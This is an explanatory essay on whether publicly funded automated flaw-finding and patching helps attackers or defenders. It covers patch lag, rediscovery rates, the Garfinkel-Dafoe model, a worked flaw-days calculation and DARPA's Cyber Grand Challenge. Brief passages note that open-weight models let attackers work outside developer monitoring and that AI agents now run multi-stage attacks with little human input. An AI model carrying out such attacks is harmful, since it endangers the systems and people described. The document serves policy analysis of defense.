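# Publicly Funded Automated Hacking and Patching: Does It Favor Attackers or Defenders When the Same State Funds AI Safety?

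## What is the cyber offense-defense balance?

The cyber offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack a computer system successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. If attacking takes far fewer resources than protection, the balance favors offense. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars used it to judge how likely rival states were to fight. In computing, the balance depends largely on mistakes in software, because many break-ins start from one. Governments now pay for systems that find and repair such mistakes automatically. Some of these governments also break into computers abroad and fund bodies that test AI models for hacking ability. Whether the public money helps attackers or defenders more depends on what happens to a mistake between the day someone writes it and the day the last machine gets the repair.

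### The life of one flaw

Imagine a small free program called Barograph that reads files from weather stations. In 2021 a volunteer adds support for a new kind of file. He assumes that a station's name will never exceed a certain length and forgets to make the program check. A longer name spills into a part of the computer's memory where it does not belong, and someone who understood this could use it to take over the machine. Programmers call an error that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend a vulnerability, or a flaw. Nobody notices this one, and over the next four years companies build Barograph into a phone app, an airport display and the controller that runs the pumps at a small-town water utility.

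In 2025 a security researcher fuzzes Barograph, meaning she uses a tool that automatically runs it on many varied inputs to see which ones crash it. Overnight, one file does. Many crashes are harmless, so she spends a week writing an exploit, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain some effect. Hers does something trivial on her own computer, which is enough to show that the flaw can be exploited. The flaw is now a zero-day, meaning the software's maker has no fix to offer yet, in this case because he doesn't know about it.

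Someone who finds a vulnerability may not be the only one who knows about it, because two parties sometimes find the same one independently (this is called rediscovery). The other finder could be a criminal group, which would keep quiet, or an intelligence service. An intelligence service might also keep quiet, although the United States and Britain each have an equities process for deciding whether to report a vulnerability or keep it for the government's own use.

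The researcher chooses coordinated disclosure. She writes privately to Barograph's maintainer, who looks after the project and decides which fixes go in, and promises to publish nothing until a fix is out or ninety days have passed. The maintainer has a day job, and he needs three weeks to write the fix, called a patch, and check that it does not break the airport display. Once he releases it, the flaw gets a numbered entry, called a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The number lets people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

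Attacks now become easier because the flaw is an n-day, meaning it is publicly known and has a fix but remains open on machines that haven't been updated. Anyone can read the catalogue entry and study the fix. The phone app updates itself within two days, while the airport waits for its monthly maintenance night. The water utility, which has one technician and a supplier who must approve every change, installs the patch after eleven months. This delay, known as patch lag, exposes the utility to people who could never have found the flaw on their own. The safe delay is also getting shorter. In the first interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that defenders sometimes have days to deal with a flaw after disclosure, and they expected AI to shorten that time further.

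A cyber reasoning system does the skilled work of finding vulnerabilities, demonstrating them and writing patches without human help. By itself, it does not give maintainers more time to review its output, and it does not install the patches at a water utility.

### The same skill on both sides

Finding software flaws is a dual-use skill because it helps both people who fix the flaws and people who attack with them. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, gives the example of penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems in a controlled way because this is one of the best methods of protecting them. Slayton concludes that a state can maintain its offensive skills by practicing defense, without attacking anyone or hoarding flaws that leave its own infrastructure exposed. But if defensive work keeps a state ready for offense,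 then money for defensive flaw-finding also builds an ability to attack.

AI models pose the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that a model which quickly discovers vulnerabilities can help an attacker exploit them or help a defender patch them first. A developer who makes the model refuse every request about hacking will therefore also hinder defenders. Some developers have instead tried differential access, giving defenders a powerful tool earlier or with fewer limits than everyone else. That only works while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so attackers can use it offline without a company monitoring them.

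The two sides' tasks are less symmetrical after a vulnerability is discovered. An attacker needs only a working exploit, and it matters little if it fails on some machines, while a defender needs a repair that leaves everything else running. Defenders also face an obstacle to using AI tools that attackers do not. Bengio and colleagues note that these tools still lack standard quality assurance methods, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential.

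### Counting the costs

The definition at the top sounds simple, but writers on the subject mean somewhat different things by it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in security, defines the balance as the comparative investment each side needs in order to win. Slayton wants benefits in the comparison as well:

(benefit of offense − cost of offense) relative to (benefit of defense − cost of defense)

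Some made-up numbers show why the choice matters. Suppose a criminal group spends $40,000 on an exploit for Barograph, while the water utility could have closed the hole promptly for $15,000. Defense looks cheaper on costs alone, but the group can reuse its exploit. If 500 utilities run the same controller, the attacker's development cost is $80 per target, while the utilities together would have to spend $7.5 million. Defense also has economies of scale, since the maintainer writes the patch only once, but each utility still has to install it. And if none of the utilities has anything worth stealing or would pay a ransom, the group gains almost nothing and will probably go elsewhere, however cheap the attack.

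Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists still more meanings of the balance, including how tempted states are to attack, how much damage attacks do, how much influence a weak country gains by threatening a strong one, and how much security inconveniences ordinary users. Cost is also hard to use as a measure, because published estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. He thinks it more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance, wherever it stood before. This seems like the right question for publicly funded flaw-finding, since a program can help defenders a good deal and still leave them behind attackers.

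Many policymakers assume that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, usually because an attacker needs only one critical flaw while a defender has to find and patch them all. But an attack commonly takes several steps, and the defender may catch the intruder at any of them. Lohn gathered nine arguments for each side from the literature and found no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense. Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies who is attacking whom, and when. The more formal arguments, about how many flaws exist and who finds them first, need separate treatment.

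Lohn divides attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who hack for a political cause), thrill seekers and insiders. A state can pay a large team to find a zero-day and wait months to use it. A thrill seeker mostly runs tools that others have published, so a cheap AI model that can write exploits probably adds more to the thrill seeker's abilities than to the state's.

Targets differ just as much in how well they can defend themselves. Large banks and technology firms have security teams working around the clock, which small organizations cannot afford. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, singles out open-source software projects, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities as particularly vulnerable. Arguments about what happens when both sides invest more may not apply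 to such targets. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

The attacker's goal matters too. Slayton estimated the costs of Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. Damaging machinery takes detailed knowledge of how it works, and engineers often know much that isn't stored on any computer. She estimates that Stuxnet likely cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Yet both sides valued the program so highly that each believed the benefits greatly exceeded its costs. This is a 2017 estimate for one operation, so it can't settle much about attacks in general. Her finding that most of the cost on both sides was skilled labor may be more lasting. That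 labor included the hackers who find zero-days and the administrators who look after the systems. AI systems have started to do this work, so costs are changing for both attackers and defenders.

The balance can also change over time. The Barograph flaw took substantial resources to exploit before disclosure and few afterwards, and it was useless to attackers once the last machine was patched. The balance for AI as a whole may also shift. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, predicts that AI will favor attackers in the near term because it speeds up key stages of an attack and lowers the skill needed for sophisticated ones. Giovanni Vigna, a co-author, said in the National Academies' announcement that the advantage may shift to defenders with investment and collaboration.

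### The public bodies

In the United States, some of that money comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Department of Defense's research agency. DARPA pays outside teams to attempt projects that may well fail. It ran two prize contests for cyber reasoning systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. It also protects national security systems, which carry classified or military information.

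The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for civilian cyber defense. It helps federal agencies and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems protect themselves, and keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.

A center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for model testing. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what their models can do, focusing on cybersecurity among other risks. The center started as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence",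 as Giella (2026) recounts in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier assessments carry the name CAISI.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organizations on defense and helps them through serious attacks. It is part of the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the signals intelligence agency that, like the NSA, spies on foreign communications and computers. The NCSC has predicted that by 2027 AI will almost certainly make offense more effective and efficient, while also giving defenders an opportunity for better tools.

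The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, and has assessed models jointly with its American counterpart.

The US government funds machines that find software flaws and urges everyone else to patch, but it also employs hackers for whom unpatched flaws are useful. It also tests private companies' models for the ability to do what those hackers do. These roles overlap in practice, since NIST lists coordinating with the Department of Defense and the intelligence community on evaluations among the center's duties. Whether one government can do all of this well is a separate question from whether defenders have the advantage.

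### Two official verdicts

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI "remains uncertain". Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international organizations helped to nominate its advisory panel. They had strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but could not tell how much difference it made, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. They add that the outcome depends in part on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. Governments have yet to make some of these choices. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, so it leaves out the many flaws that AI found in 2026.

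The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had almost another year of evidence when it published *AI and Cybersecurity* on November 20, 2026. The auditors found that AI lets attackers increase the reach and impact of traditional attacks, and that it also helps defenders do more, such as spot vulnerabilities in source code. In the report's highlights, GAO does not say whether attackers or defenders gain more, but it lists as an emerging trend AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input.

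Patching software cannot stop some attacks. In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and used stolen credentials to get into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. From GAO's description, the attacker did not need a software flaw, so even a perfect cyber reasoning system would not have helped the victims.

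GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in offense or defense, and the National Academies reached a similar conclusion. Without such criteria, it is hard to check any claim about whether AI favors attackers or defenders. GAO set out 16 policy options for lawmakers, agencies and industry, including expanding the environments for testing AI and validating the output of AI security tools before and during use.

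## When does finding more flaws help the defender?

Finding a flaw helps defenders if an attacker already knows of it or would have found it later. If no attacker would ever have found it, publishing a fix mostly shows attackers where to look, and machines without the fix become less safe for a while. So the value of a flaw-finding program depends heavily on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and on how long machines go without the fixes.

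### Whether flaws run out

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) summarizes the argument of a 2005 paper by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* Rescorla claimed that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one. Defenders who search harder would then eliminate few of the flaws that attackers know about, and if both sides searched harder, attackers would gain.

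Dan Geer, then chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investment firm, asked in a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. He proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for flaws and then publish them all. If flaws are sparse, each fix leaves attackers with noticeably fewer. If they are dense, the government could keep buying forever and barely reduce the supply. The same worry applies to a government that pays for machines to find flaws.

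Slayton describes the problem as a race in which attackers and defenders hunt for randomly scattered vulnerabilities. Large and complex systems have more of them, so the defender is less likely to find them all first. But Slayton does not think the defender has to search at random. A software maker can check for common errors before release, and a defender has complete access to its own system while an attacker sees only parts of it. She wrote in 2017 that defenses had until then failed largely because of poor management.

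### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe turned the race into a simple model. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. A flaw counts as a zero-day if the attacker has found it and the defender has not. Then

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The left part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the right part is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Take a system with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, the highest number possible when both sides find equally many flaws. If each finds 90, the expected number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, because extra investment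 on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

As the defender finds more flaws, the attacker has to find more to get each zero-day. If the defender has found 10 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find 1.1 on average to get one that the defender missed, and this rises to 10 if the defender has found 90. The attacker's total number of zero-days still grows in the early stage because the attacker's additional finds outweigh the growing share that the defender has also found.

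The model's results match Rescorla's view when effort is low, since two small random samples rarely overlap, but not when effort is high and the defender starts to use up the supply of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' finds are unrelated, that effort uncovers flaws at a constant rate, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. They report that the pattern holds even if finds are correlated or returns diminish. The assumption about new flaws is harder to accept, since programmers change most software constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders would gain a decisive advantage only if they could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. AI may both help and hurt defenders here, because Lohn expects it to produce more code for them to protect as well as tools for cleaning up old code.

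Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can say directly where on this curve we are. The speed at which searchers run dry gives a clue. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, used earlier studies showing that the rate of discovery falls off as a power law:

R = C × t^(−α)

R is the number of new flaws found per week, C is the starting rate, and t is the number of weeks spent searching. The exponent α measures how quickly flaws become harder to find. It was between 2 and 4 for basic fuzzing, depending on the program, and about 0.4 for a group of people submitting flaws to a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports.

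An exponent above 1 means the total is finite. Lohn and Jackson's technical companion (2022) estimates C at 85.5 for the fuzzer and 6 for the people. With α = 3, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws after its first week, nearly all within a few months, and then practically stops. The people find about 97 between the end of the first week and the end of the first year. After ten years they have found over 400 and still find a new one about every two weeks. The numbers come from different software, so they don't show that people beat fuzzers by any particular margin, but the people show no sign of running out. Lohn wrote in 2025 that the supply of vulnerabilities is probably not infinite, but that humans find them at a rate consistent with an infinite supply.

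Lohn and Jackson conclude that funders should want faster discovery tools but be wary of more creative ones. A fast tool with a high exponent can clear out the flaws within its reach before a program goes on sale. A creative tool keeps finding flaws for years after release, and each one requires another patch. This advice seems too strong, because defenders gain from a late discovery if everyone installs the fix promptly, and attackers can build creative tools whether or not a government funds defensive ones. But it does follow that better flaw-finding tools make slow patching more harmful.

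### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The two best-known estimates of rediscovery both date from 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept for its own use. It estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in web browsers and Android. It found that two or more parties independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year.

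Much of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that professional exploit developers had chosen to keep, which were probably harder to find than most. They also counted a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public. They would have missed any that another intelligence service kept secret, so their figure may be too low. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicates among flaws reported to software makers. Many people search popular browsers, often for bounties and with similar tools, so they tend to find the same easy flaws. The higher figure is therefore a poor guide to obscure software.

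Neither dataset measures what share of the flaws defenders find are already known to attackers, which would be useful to know for a public flaw-finding program. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the RAND study the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery up to 2019, but said it was not conclusive. The range also matters for secrecy, since an agency that keeps a flaw for itself is betting that nobody else will find it.

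These estimates mostly describe human searchers. If attackers and defenders use the same few AI models, they might find the same flaws more often. Garfinkel and Dafoe raise this possibility for automated tools in general and show that more overlap would favor the defender. An AI model may have biases, such as looking for some kinds of flaw before others, and its copies share them. Lohn mentions such biases but notes that one can simply instruct a model to vary its approach. An attacker who knows which model the defenders use has good reason to do that, or to focus on the parts of a program where that model performs badly.

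Lohn describes two scenarios in which a stronger AI system defends against a weaker one. In the first, both draw at random from a common pool of weaknesses. The defender finds a million and the attacker only a thousand, but the attacker succeeds if any of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. Even a defender that has found 99.9 percent of the pool leaves this attacker about a 63 percent chance of holding at least one weakness that still works. In the second, the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds and more, so the attacker gets nothing. Reality presumably lies somewhere between. Running several models on the same software and counting the flaws they find in common could show more precisely where, and in 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested gathering this kind of data for automated tools.

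More overlap has a downside for defenders who are slow to act. If many attackers use similar models, several may find the same unpatched flaw at about the same time.

### From the fix to the machine

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being a threat once the defender has found it. This makes sense because they were counting zero-days, but an n-day can do just as much damage to an unpatched machine.

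Lohn and Jackson put together the evidence on timing up to 2022. About 80 percent of vulnerabilities had a patch on the day of disclosure, and about 80 percent of the rest got one within two months. Attackers were somewhat slower, with exploits available for about half of vulnerabilities within 50 days. Installation was the slowest part. After 100 days, only about half of machines had the patch for half of the vulnerabilities. The technical companion fits this with an exponential curve:

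share of machines patched after t days = 1 − e^(−t/144)

On this curve only 19 percent of machines have the patch after 30 days, and 8 percent still lack it after a year. If people installed patches five times as fast, 65 percent of machines would have it after 30 days.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a model in which software writes both exploits and patches instantly. In that case, 30 percent more systems would be exposed on day 100 than under 2022 conditions. Patch writers already had a head start, so instant patches save them little time, while instant exploits save attackers weeks during which most machines are still unpatched. In the same model, installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about a quarter. CSET also says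 this would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent", which is impossible and presumably means that the number would fall to a fraction of its former level.

Some sectors patch much more slowly than Lohn and Jackson's average. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Jen Roberts says that in health care "it takes 491 days on average to patch software." Roberts is an office director at the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which paid for part of the AI Cyber Challenge. The article gives no source for the number, and a few very old machines could raise the average even if most are patched quickly. But *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also singles out hospitals and public utilities as places where patching disrupts work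 that can't easily stop.

### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how overlap and patch lag work together. Suppose a public program finds 60 flaws in some widely used software. Attackers already know 12 of them, and only the defenders know the other 48. Without the program, each flaw would have stayed open for 600 days. The net benefit, in flaw-days (one flaw open to attack for one day), is

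a(H − L) − bLq

Here a is the number of flaws that both attackers and defenders found (12), and b is the number that only defenders found (48). H is how long a flaw would otherwise stay open (600 days), L is the patch lag, and q is the chance that attackers turn a published fix into an attack.

The program shortens the life of each shared flaw from H days to L, which gives the gain on the left. The loss on the right arises because publishing fixes for the other 48 flaws reveals them to attackers, who with probability q get L days to use each one. The table applies the formula to several patch lags, including those of the phone app and the water utility from the Barograph example and the average lag implied by Lohn and Jackson's curve.

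| Patch lag (L) | Gain in flaw-days | Largest possible loss (q = 1) | Defenders lose if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (phone app) | 7,176 | 96 | never |
| 30 days | 6,840 | 1,440 | never |
| 144 days (Lohn and Jackson's curve) | 5,472 | 6,912 | 79% |
| 330 days (water utility) | 3,240 | 15,840 | 20% |
| 491 days (Roberts's figure) | 1,308 | 23,568 | 5.5% |

Defenders benefit even if attackers exploit every fix (q = 1), as long as the patch lag is shorter than H × a/(a + b), which here is 120 days. A lag of 30 days meets this condition. If the lag is 491 days, defenders are worse off once attackers exploit more than about one fix in eighteen.

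This limit depends heavily on the overlap. If attackers already knew only 3 of the 60 flaws, the safe lag would shrink to 30 days, and organizations with a lag of 491 days would lose once q passed 1.2 percent. If attackers knew 30 of the 60, the safe lag would be 300 days, and the same organizations would lose only once q passed 22 percent. So if similar AI models do find similar flaws, public flaw-finding becomes safer even for fairly slow organizations. But the 2017 rediscovery rates don't fit the formula directly, because they measure matches over a year, not the share of flaws attackers already know when a fix comes out.

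The 5.5 percent figure is probably too pessimistic. The table holds H at 600 days for everyone, but a hospital that takes 491 days to install today's fix would also be slow to install a later one. If H grew with the patch lag, the gain at 491 days would stay at 6,840 and the break-even chance would rise to 29 percent. The formula also omits the benefit of removing flaws that attackers, who keep searching, would have found next year.

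Other effects that the formula leaves out favor the attacker. Publishing a fix for a shared flaw may alert criminals who didn't know about it, and a bad patch can break a system or open a new hole. The formula also treats all flaws as equally dangerous and ignores the maintainer's time. It doesn't apply to services that a company runs on its own servers, where the company can install a fix before telling anyone about the flaw.

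The hardest number to estimate is q. Lohn and Jackson found that half of vulnerabilities had exploits within 50 days, but this doesn't establish that q is high, because working code in an archive may never be used against a particular target, such as a hospital. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, doubts that analysts will ever predict the success of cyber operations with useful precision. Her laborious study of Stuxnet, one of the best-documented attacks, gave only order-of-magnitude cost estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for the attackers and tens of millions for Iran. In 2015 she asked an organizer of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts an intrusion takes. He said they didn't record this because counting would distract the intruders, and that the exercises weren't realistic enough to be a good source of data. The formula is therefore better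 for seeing which numbers matter than for forecasting.

### The arguments of 2025

Most of the debate over whether AI favors attackers or defenders has not used formulas. Lohn lists nine arguments for each side without endorsing any of them, and they cover most of what people say.

| Reasons defenders might have the advantage | Reasons attackers might have the advantage |
|---|---|
| They design and configure the systems | One successful campaign is often enough |
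| They can keep backups and manual controls | They choose whom to attack |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose when |
| They can run powerful computers on site | They choose their goal |
| An attack has to get past every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| They outnumber attackers and share information | Defenders need their systems to stay reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
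| Attacks risk retaliation | Defenders repeat the same mistakes in many places |
| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems depend on a few shared parts |

An attack has to get past every layer of defense, but an attacker who can keep trying often needs only one success. Suppose a network has five layers of protection and an attacker gets past each one half the time. A single attempt succeeds about 3 percent of the time, but a hundred independent attempts give a 96 percent chance of at least one success. If the defender improves each layer so that an attacker gets past it only one time in five, the chance over a hundred attempts drops to about 3 percent. Cheap AI attackers raise the number of attempts, and AI defenders can improve the layers or add more. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defender, so repeated attacks are riskier for the attacker than this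 calculation implies.

Several arguments that defenders have the advantage are weaker for finding flaws than for fighting off an intruder. A defender can run a large AI model on its own computers, while an intruder risks detection by running one on the victim's network or sending out a lot of data. But Lohn points out that an attacker can search open-source software for flaws without touching the victim's machines. The attacker can then use as much computing power as it can pay for.

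The number of defenders matters more. When one of them finds a flaw in a shared component, everyone who uses the component can get the fix. Attackers have less reason to share, because defenders read hacker forums too. This is probably the best argument on the list for publicly funding flaw-finding, but it holds only if people install the fixes, and concerns about reliability and bureaucracy are two of the main reasons they don't. Lohn therefore sees more room for AI to speed up testing and installing updates than writing them. An AI system that could tell a hospital whether a patch would crash its scanners might do more good than one that wrote the patch an hour sooner.

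In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) argues that AI has on balance helped defenders so far but could come to favor attackers. One of his reasons is the cost of running the best models. Older security tools needed little computing power, so a defender could run them everywhere. If the strongest models stay expensive, a defender may not be able to afford to run them on its whole system, while an attacker can pick one part and search it thoroughly.

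Suppose a thorough search costs $5,000 per component and a company uses 2,000 components. Searching them all would cost the company $10 million, while an attacker could search ten promising components for $50,000. But thousands of companies use many of the same components, so a government or an industry group could pay for a single search of each that serves all of them. Withers's argument is therefore strongest for software that only one organization uses, such as a hospital's home-made scheduling system, which a public program would be unlikely to search.

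Withers also worries about AI systems that carry out a whole attack without human help. Sophisticated operations have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which may be one reason cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He wrote in September 2025 that AI systems showed only early signs of being able to run a whole attack alone. The Government Accountability Office has since listed agents that carry out several stages of an attack as an emerging trend. Better flaw-finding would help against such attacks only where they need an unpatched flaw.

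His last reason is that AI tools are unreliable, which hurts defenders more than attackers. This fits the slow patch installation in Lohn and Jackson's data, since organizations delay partly because they fear faulty patches.

*Deception and Detection* (Maschmeyer, 2025) argues that AI favors defenders, because attackers need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defenders need to recognize patterns, which the models do well. This may be right about intruders trying to stay hidden in a network, but it applies less to finding flaws, where the searcher does not need to deceive anybody and a computer can often check whether the result works. Even if AI favors defenders after a break-in, it could still help attackers find ways in. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly argues that defenders will have a long-term advantage, but it also expects a period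 in which attackers using AI exploit defenders who are slow to adopt it.

### Organizations that patch late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, is about these slow defenders, which it calls trailing-edge organizations. These firms rely on old software, leave security jobs unfilled and install patches late. They seem to be common. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

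Murphy and Stone argue that many easily hacked firms have survived because skilled attackers are scarce. A person has to choose the target, adapt the exploit and find a way through an unfamiliar network, and many people who can do this have well-paid legal jobs. This scarcity can make a small firm unprofitable to attack. In a hypothetical case, an attack with a one-in-ten chance of earning $5,000 has an expected return of $500, so a criminal whose time costs $2,000 will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the firm's security hasn't changed.

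AI also shortens the time the firm has to react. Murphy and Stone cite the RAND study's finding that it takes about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. A firm that patched within two weeks used to have a fair chance of being in time, but it will be too late if an AI system writes the exploit in a day. Murphy and Stone conclude that matching today's best defenders won't be enough for slow firms, because the standard is rising.

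Murphy and Stone argue that trailing-edge firms usually raise their spending only after a serious attack. This undercuts an assumption behind the optimistic half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, that the defender's investment keeps pace with the attacker's. A government-funded program can find flaws for these firms, which raises D, the number of flaws that defenders find, but the firms still have to install the fixes.

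Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, in which attackers trick people with false emails, supports the same conclusion. They found that AI-written messages might not greatly change the threat to organizations that attackers already target. An attacker who wants to avoid detection sends each organization only a handful of messages, and people can write that many without AI. The threat may change more for organizations that were never worth a human attacker's time.

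Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, every organization could configure its defenses as well as the best-protected large companies do. Small organizations might become harder targets than large ones, because they have less to defend. Automatic updates have already made patching faster with little effort from users. But a water utility can't restart its pumps whenever an update arrives, and someone would have to pay for and trust the AI system that maintained them.

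The worked example shows that the public program could help some defenders and harm others. Suppose attackers turn 30 percent of published fixes into attacks. The phone app, with its two-day patch lag, gains more than 7,100 flaw-days of safety from the program. The water utility, with its eleven-month lag, loses about 1,500. If the utility's lag were three months, it would gain more than 4,800 from the same program.

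## What did the Cyber Grand Challenge prove?

In the early 2010s, tools could help people find software flaws, but a person still had to choose where to look, write the exploit and repair the program. DARPA set up the Cyber Grand Challenge to see whether machines could do all of this without people. On its *CGC* program page, the agency called this work "effectively artisanal" and hoped that automation might someday overturn "today's attacker-dominated status quo". The contest had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM.

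In 2014, 104 teams registered, and 28 of them reached the qualifying round the next year, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*. Each team's system had 24 hours to find flaws in 131 unfamiliar programs and write repaired versions. Price, Zhivich and colleagues designed the scoring so that a system that only attacked earned nothing, while one that only patched could earn half the maximum (*House Rules*, 2018). Seven teams reached the final. One of the teams that crashed the most programs missed it because its patches performed badly, as Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish*.

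None of their systems used machine learning, as Cary (2021) points out in *Robot Hacking Games*, a CSET study. They combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would make a program reach a particular point in its code. Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that his team's system, Mayhem, found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing, but often only after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the code.

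### The rules of the game

The final was a game of capture the flag, which human hackers have played for years. Each team defends a computer running the same programs as its rivals' computers and tries to steal secret data from them. DARPA gave each system 64 powerful servers, cut them off from the outside world and let nobody intervene. The systems sent their attacks and patches to a referee, which ran both.

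The organizers wrote 82 small programs with planted flaws for the final. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services, such as sending data or reserving memory. Linux has more than 300 of these calls, and a tool that analyzes Linux programs needs a model of each call they use. DECREE had seven calls and could not store files. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) writes that many of its members considered this simplification the biggest factor in making the contest possible.

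In every round, a system earned points for each program in play:

points = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly and at close to its old speed. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals that the system broke into. A system that left a program unchanged, broke into no rivals through it and was not broken into itself earned 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points. If it also broke into two rivals, it earned about 267, and the most it could earn was 400.

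Price and colleagues included availability because it is easy to make a perfectly secure program that does nothing. They allowed a 5 percent slowdown without penalty, to match what industry would accept from a security product, but beyond that the score fell quickly. A patch that cut availability to 0.8 also reduced what the system earned from defense and attack by a fifth. Brumley writes that if a patch exceeded the 5 percent limit, it may have been better to keep running the original, flawed program.

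Installing a patch also took the program offline for one round, in which it scored nothing and rivals could study the patch. If rivals were breaking in every round, a good patch lost 100 points once and gained 100 in each later round. Patching a program that nobody was attacking lost 200 points and gained none.

### The final of August 2016

The seven systems played 96 rounds in about nine hours on August 4, 2016, before an audience in Las Vegas. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. Second and third place paid $1 million and $750,000. The table uses Team Shellphish's figures.

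| System | Points | Programs on which it broke into a rival | Its own programs that rivals broke into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

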